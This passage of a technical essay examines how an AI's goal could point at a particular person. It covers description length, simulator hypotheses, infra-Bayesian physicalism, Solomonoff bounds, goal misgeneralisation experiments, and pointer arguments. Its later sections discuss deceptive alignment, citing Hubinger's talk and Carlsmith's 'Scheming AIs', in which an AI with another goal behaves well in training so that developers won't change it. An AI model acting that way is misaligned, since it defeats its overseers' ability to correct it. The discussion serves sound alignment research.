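Longer fingerprints are the simplest remedy for accidental matches, so Leake and Persson plan to give the AI very large collections of observations. They suggest that a program could fetch each entry from the internet when the AI looks it up, instead of reading it from a fixed file. The observations could then cover far more of the world than anyone could download beforehand.

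A simulator who invented a fake world from scratch would have to keep its whole record consistent, and the longer the AI observed it, the more chances the AI would have to find a mistake. But a simulator who ran our universe's laws from the same initial condition could reproduce every observation exactly, so no number of observations would add to the margin between our universe and the simulation.

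Leake and Persson also considered locating the AI's own code or its final action, to tie the search more closely to the real AI. They weren't convinced that this would do much to prevent the failures they were worried about. A simulator that reproduced the AI's surroundings would also reproduce its code and actions.

### Locating an agent by the computations physics runs

Kosoy and Appel propose removing the bridge rule from the hypotheses, which would also remove the simulator's main advantage. In their theory, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. An agent locates itself by working out where in the universe its source code runs.

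To do this, the theory needs a test for whether physics runs a given computation. Suppose there are two programs that each output 0 or 1, and a lamp that is on exactly when the first program outputs 1. The lamp is on. If the first program's output were different, the lamp would be off, but the second program's output could be different without contradicting anything in the physical world. In this world, physics therefore runs the first computation and not the second. The *bridge transform* is a mathematical operation that generalises this test. It also covers cases in which the physical state gives some information about a computation without fixing its output.

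An AI can apply the test to its own code, which takes a history of observations and outputs an action. If some part of the physical world depends on that output, the universe contains the AI with that history. A bridge rule that could translate a dust cloud's motion into observations and actions is no longer enough to make the cloud qualify, because changing the code's output would not change the dust.

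The same change makes odd exceptions take longer to describe, because a hypothesis has to state its laws in physical terms. The condition "when someone covers this particular camera with a towel" is long in those terms. Under the theory, copies of the AI with false memories also don't count, because the AI treats its choice after a given history as real only if the universe also ran its code at each earlier step of that history.

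Mu can no longer gain weight by storing camera images in a convenient place. But Mu's simulation may still run Kappa's code, so Kappa would find itself in both our universe and Mu's. Their relative weights would then depend largely on the lengths of their laws and initial conditions. If Mu's were 20 bits shorter, its universe would again have about a million times the weight of ours. Removing the bridge rule therefore protects Kappa only if universes that contain simulators like Mu aren't much simpler than ours.

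The theory was also unfinished when Kosoy and Appel presented it. They restricted it to finite sets of states and a finite time, and they hadn't yet proved that their agents learn faster than standard ones. They say most of the justification for the bridge transform comes from its mathematical properties, not from the intuition about changing outputs. The lamp example makes the definition plausible, but it doesn't show that the definition gives the right answer for a brain or a damaged computer.

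This method is harder to use on a human than on an AI, because the AI is assumed to have access to its own source code, while Ana has none to look up. Someone would have to write a program that acts as she does and then ask where the universe runs it, which brings back the problem of finding a model of Ana that is more than a copy of her record. Her brain also changes from day to day, so a program that matched her exactly on Monday might not be running anywhere by Friday. A looser test would still find her, but it might also find people who resemble her, and whoever writes the goal would have to decide how much resemblance is enough.

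## What an AI already knows, and who pays for the address

The bit counts in earlier sections assume a reference machine that starts with only a program. A household robot might receive its goal after it has read much of the internet and spent a month in Ana's kitchen. The relevant number is the conditional description length K(Ana | what the robot knows). In plain text, "the user" takes 64 bits and "Ana" takes 24, so a robot that already connects these words with the right person needs very few bits to locate her.

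This is the strongest reply to the worry that pointing at a person takes too many bits. It is compatible with the earlier figures, because

K(Ana) ≤ K(knowledge) + K(Ana | knowledge) + constant.

The robot's sensors give it the bits that the phrase "the user" leaves out. A view that fits only one place in 1,024 supplies 10 bits about where the robot is. Thirty-three such independent observations would supply all 330 bits of an address accurate to a metre and a second. Ana doesn't have to write any of these bits down, because she supplied them by switching the robot on in her kitchen.

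The saving can't extend to everyone, though, because the counting argument holds whatever the robot knows. Even with a complete directory of 7 billion people, it still needs about 33 bits to pick out a typical one. "The user" can be much shorter because, like a demonstrative, it relies on the robot's relation to one person. If Ana sells her robot, "the user" will come to mean the buyer, whether or not she intended that.

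### What the missing bits cost to learn

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that an ideal learner could acquire an address cheaply. His theorem concerns a predictor that receives bits from an unknown source and gives a probability for each bit before seeing it. The source may involve chance, but some program must be able to compute its probabilities. The predictor's error at each step is the square of the difference between its probability and the true one. If it uses the universal prior, its expected errors over an endless sequence add up to at most

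(ln 2 / 2) · K(source),

apart from a constant. The derivation in Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, can be put in five steps:

1. The universal prior gives the true source a weight of about 2^(−K(source)). It therefore gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability that the true source gives it.
2. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities can't exceed K(source) bits, which is K(source) · ln 2 in natural logarithms.
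3. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each prediction.
4. The expected value of each term, called the relative entropy, measures how far the prediction is from the truth. The squared error is never more than half of it.
5. The squared errors therefore add up to at most half of K(source) · ln 2.

An address of 800 bits, nearly long enough to specify a Planck-sized place and time in the observable universe, raises the limit by about 277, since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. A predictor that gives even odds to a bit that is certain to be 1 makes a squared error of 0.25, so 277 would cover about 1,100 such predictions. Step 2 gives a tighter limit of 800 predictions in this case, because each one uses up a whole bit of the address. A camera produces far more than 800 bits in a second, and over a million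 bits of camera data, the address adds less than 0.0003 per bit to the limit.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar result for a deterministic source. For each bit, the predictor's shortfall is 1 minus the probability it gave the correct value. These shortfalls add up to at most K · ln 2, or about 555 when K is 800 bits.

When chance is involved, the number of wrong guesses can grow by more than you would expect from these figures. Hutter compares the universal predictor with an informed one that uses the true probabilities. Both guess each bit at random, according to the probabilities they assign, and the informed predictor makes E mistakes on average. The universal predictor makes at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is about K · ln 2. If the source takes 800 bits to describe and E is 10,000, the limit is about 3,900 extra mistakes. If E is a million, the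 limit is about 34,000, or only 3.4 per cent of E.

### Learners that need more data

Kosoy and Appel consider this reply to their own worry about bridge rules. In their version, a learner needs to make only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to match any thousand-bit predictor. They answer that Solomonoff's predictor considers every possible program, while practical learners can need an amount of data that grows faster than linearly with description length.

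One of their examples is Thompson sampling, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts as if it were true. Kosoy and Appel cite a performance guarantee under which, by their account, the time needed grows as the square of the entropy, the number of bits the learner is missing, so doubling the missing bits would quadruple the time. Computation can also rise steeply, since a longer description means more hypotheses to test.

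They also describe a game in which an agent must enter a password to get a reward. After a wrong attempt, the agent learns only that the password was wrong, and it can try again. There are about 1.1 trillion passwords of 40 binary digits, so trying them in order takes about 550 billion attempts on average. At one attempt a second, that is about 17,000 years, and each extra digit doubles the time.

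The password game doesn't contradict Solomonoff's theorem, which limits prediction errors but not missed rewards. Before almost every attempt, the agent correctly predicts that the password will be wrong, so it predicts very well even though it earns no reward.

Finding out where one is seems much easier than guessing a password. A robot that looks out of the window can rule out most of the planet at once, and 40 questions that each halve the possibilities are enough to find one place in a trillion. Finding out what somebody wants may sometimes be more like guessing a password. If Ana could tell the robot only whether it had organised her whole life perfectly, it would learn almost nothing from each failure. So the password example does little to show that an address is hard to learn, but it does show that an AI can't always learn the rest of a goal as quickly.

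A theoretical result in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) gives Kosoy and Appel's general point more support. Li and Teng study predictors that only approximate the ideal one. They start from an existing account of why training on varied data works, in which each training sequence comes from a source chosen at random from a large collection. The predictor with the lowest expected loss weighs every source by its probability and updates those weights after each new bit. If the sources follow the universal prior, this is Solomonoff's predictor. Real training falls short of this predictor by some gap η, measured in bits of expected loss over a whole sequence.

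Averaged over all the sources, the gap does little harm, since it adds at most (ln 2) · η to the total squared error. For a single source μ, however, the added error can be of the order of η · 2^K(μ). Li and Teng prove this by building a predictor that fails only in rare circumstances:

1. Take a source that always begins with a particular sequence, and suppose that this opening has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ under the whole mixture.
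2. Replace the ideal predictor's next 1,099 predictions after this opening with coin flips, and leave all its other predictions unchanged.
3. The change almost never matters, so it adds at most about a billionth of a bit to the expected loss.
4. For the source that always begins this way, each replaced prediction adds one half to the squared error (counting the error on both symbols), or about 550 in all.

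Someone who looked only at the average loss would almost certainly miss the difference. Each further bit in a source's description adds about 0.35 to the limit on the ideal predictor's total error, but it can double the possible error of an approximate predictor.

Li and Teng deliberately built this worst case. They report that AI tools helped develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked. They ran no experiments, so their result doesn't show that training produces predictors with this fault. But it does show that Solomonoff's small number doesn't automatically carry over to a learner that is only close to ideal. A model could predict people very well on average and still be badly wrong about one unusual person.

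The result also suggests that a developer can supply the address through the training data, by giving an important group of sources a larger share of it. If the group makes up a fraction λ of the data, the part of the bound caused by imperfect training is proportional to η/λ, however rare the group was originally. A share of one per cent would limit this part to about 100η, apart from constant factors. Otherwise, it could be about a trillion times η for a single source with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰.

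### A learner inside its own world

Solomonoff's theorem also requires the true source to be among the programs the predictor considers. This is a mild condition for a predictor that only observes. An AI that acts affects what it later sees, so its own decisions become part of the source. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI considers only computable environments, but no program can compute AIXI's choices, so none of those environments can contain an exact model of AIXI.

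AIXI was meant to interact with its environment from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison with a video game player, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. They study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses one universal prior to predict both its observations and its own actions. This seems the most direct way to let an agent treat itself as part of the world.

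Wyeth and Hutter test the idea mathematically on one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct series of responses falls towards zero as the series gets longer, while the probability given by ordinary AIXI's model stays above a fixed positive number. Such action sequences can't be computable, but a person would see at once that the environment copies each digit.

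The fault arises partly because some programs in the universal prior stop without printing another digit, so the probabilities of the possible next digits add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks its actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself. Their paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how often a real system would have this problem.

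Another approach is to enlarge the set of hypotheses until it includes worlds that contain agents like the predictor. This is circular, because the predictor then has to predict agents that use the same predictor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a consistent solution exists. It uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the predictor's own probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of an earlier agent built on a similar oracle, but point out that it still assumes unlimited computation.

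In Kosoy and Appel's physicalism, an agent looks for the places where the universe runs its code. The description length of physicalism also depends on what is already known, because a prior that favours such universes has to contain the agent's code. Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent agent must have a long description by Solomonoff's standard, so an agent that started from the ordinary universal prior would need a lot of data before it took physicalism seriously. They suggest measuring description length relative to the agent's own code, at least for agents that care only about their own observations. This is conditional description length again, with the code taken as given.

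None of these theories yet gives strong guarantees about learning. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the general guarantees for learners of Kosoy and Appel's type "pretty weak", but considers the approach a plausible step towards better ones. The reply that an AI already knows its surroundings describes many real systems well, but the mathematics of an agent that learns its own place in the world is much less complete than that of a predictor that only observes.

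### Referents that agree so far

Even a perfect learner can't use observations to separate two hypotheses that predict the same observations. Suppose hypothesis A has a description d bits shorter than B's. After some observations, the odds in favour of A are

2^d × (probability of the observations under A) / (probability of the observations under B).

If A and B predict different things, enough data will overcome any starting advantage, but this may take many observations. Suppose A gives an event a 51 per cent chance each time and B, which is true, gives it 50 per cent. Each observation then favours B by about 0.0003 bits on average, so it takes about 69,000 observations to offset a description 20 bits longer. If A and B always give the observations the same probability, the fraction equals 1 and the odds stay at 2^d, the value set by the prior, however much data the AI collects.

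The same is true of what a goal refers to. Suppose only Ana uses her laptop for a year, and the AI on it learns its goal from examples of good and bad behaviour. "Do what Ana wants" and "do what the person at the keyboard wants" fit every example equally well. If the second takes 15 fewer bits to describe, given everything the AI knows, it is about 33,000 times as likely under the universal prior. Another year of examples with Ana at the keyboard wouldn't change this ratio.

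One day Ana's brother starts typing on her laptop. The AI may recognise him immediately and so learn that the two descriptions pick out different people. But his arrival isn't evidence about which person the goal refers to, because both versions of the goal are compatible with Ana having a brother who borrows her laptop. To settle this, the AI needs evidence about the goal itself, such as an example in which it should have refused him.

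Ana could also tell the AI, "I meant me." That would help only if the AI already treated her statements as evidence about its goal, and even then it might not be able to tell whether her brother's statements count too. Somebody has to supply the rule for whose corrections count, because the AI's knowledge of the world doesn't supply it. The rule may be short, since the AI already knows so much about both of them.

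Experiments have shown the same problem with simpler referents. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a program that learned to play a video game with a gold coin at the edge of the screen. The coin was always in the same place during training, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The program learned to go to the right. In another example, a network learned to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours were swapped, it sorted the shapes by colour, although sorting by shape would have fitted the training data equally well.

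Moving the coin during training would separate the two goals. For Ana's laptop, the designers could include examples in which other people type and the AI should ignore them. But that works only for rivals that the designers think of and can test. It wouldn't separate Ana from an imitator who behaved exactly as she would in every test.

### Pointers inside a trained network

In a modern AI, nobody writes the goal as a program. The system is a neural network, and training repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its performance. Any goal the network ends up with must be somewhere in those numbers. There is a well-known argument that it could take up very little room:

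1. To do well on many tasks, the network has to learn a detailed model of the world, including people and what they want.
2. A network that pursues a goal about people could store a separate account of what they want, or it could use the account already in its model.
3. Using the existing account takes only a pointer to the right part of the model.
4. A pointer is much shorter than a second copy, so training that favours simple networks should favour the pointer.

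The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) estimates that if a model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, a pointer to any one of them takes 50 bits, which would need at most about 50 extra parameters. In a network with a trillion parameters, that is one in 20 billion. In the earlier example, locating Ana from the laws of physics took about two million bits for the address, the bridge rule and the extraction procedure. If a network has already learned a concept that matches her wishes, it acquired nearly all of that information during training.

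Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on how training treats simplicity. Under the universal prior, a goal that takes 50 more bits than a rival has about 10¹⁵ times less weight. If training responds instead to the proportion of the model's parameters that a goal uses, 50 in a trillion would make almost no difference. We therefore can't use the pointer argument to work out how strongly training favours one goal over another without knowing how training weighs the extra bits.

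The argument first became prominent in discussions of deceptive alignment, in which an AI with some other goal behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. Hubinger's talk uses an analogy, which he credits to Buck Shlegeris, about a God who wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, so he has his own copy of the goal. Martin Luther has a pointer to the goal, because he wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* completes the analogy with Blaise Pascal, who stands for the deceptive AI.

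*Does SGD produce deceptive alignment* argues that there won't be many Luthers, because pointing robustly at the Bible is difficult, but that there can be many Pascals, since anyone with Pascal's beliefs about God could become one. It concludes that we should expect a deceptive AI by default, unless stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, systematically favours the other kinds. It argues that SGD does the opposite.

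A 50-bit pointer can be difficult to get right because a pointer to the wrong concept is just as short. "What Ana wants", "what Ana says she wants" and "what would make Ana press the approval button" may all be concepts in a good model of the world, with pointers of about the same length. A bias towards short descriptions therefore does not strongly favour the first. Training will select it only if the examples distinguish it from the other two or something else in the training process favours it.

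The claim about many Pascals is also a counting argument. It shows at most that deceptive goals outnumber the others, but training doesn't pick a network at random. In the colour experiment, for example, colour and shape were equally good rules, yet the network consistently learned colour.

### What simplicity can predict about training

Hubinger thinks the biases of training are poorly understood, and he considers two possibilities. With *low path dependence*, similar training runs produce much the same network, usually the simplest that fits the data, while with *high path dependence*, the result depends on what the network learns first. In that case, a short pointer would have an advantage only if training could reach it through a series of small improvements.

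His evidence is mixed. When researchers trained copies of BERT, an early language model, further on the same data, some copies performed very differently from others on new tasks. In other experiments, networks trained on arithmetic for long enough all learned an exact method, however disorderly their early progress was. Other researchers found that training produces a particular network about as often as choosing parameters at random does, counting only random networks that fit the data. This suggests that the route training takes matters little. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. None of these experiments measured whether a network stored a goal as a pointer, so they bear on the argument only indirectly.

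Another objection is that a network may have no separate place to put a pointer. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, in which one part of a system contains the goal and the rest works out how to achieve it, from a "messy" kind made up of many habits, impulses and rules of thumb. Changing one pointer could change a clean system's goal. In a messy system, the same change might require adjustments throughout the network, in which case the 50-parameter estimate would be much too low.

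Carlsmith gives the example of two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Fred enjoys the work and doesn't care about the animals. They are equally clever and strong, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him hesitate. If networks' goals also affect how they work, two networks with different goals may differ in ability, and comparing the lengths of their goals would not account for this.

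Carlsmith thinks people fall between the two kinds, and expects the same of AIs at around human level. People can plan flexibly for a task they have never seen, but they also take a biscuit because they happened to walk past the jar. He accepts that an AI may need flexible planning for difficult and varied work, so the objection doesn't rule out pointers. It does mean that a short description of a goal in English, or a short reference to a concept in the network's model, may be a poor guide to how much of the network has to change for it to pursue that goal.

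A direct test could follow the design of the coin experiment. Researchers could train a network on examples in which the owner of an account always typed the instructions, then let somebody else type and see whose wishes the network followed. They could repeat the training several times to find out whether the result depended on the path training took. They could also check for anything like a pointer by looking for parameters that switched the network from one person to the other without affecting its abilities. The coin and colour experiments support the general claim that training must settle on one of the referents that fit equally well, but they don't show whose wishes such a network would follow.
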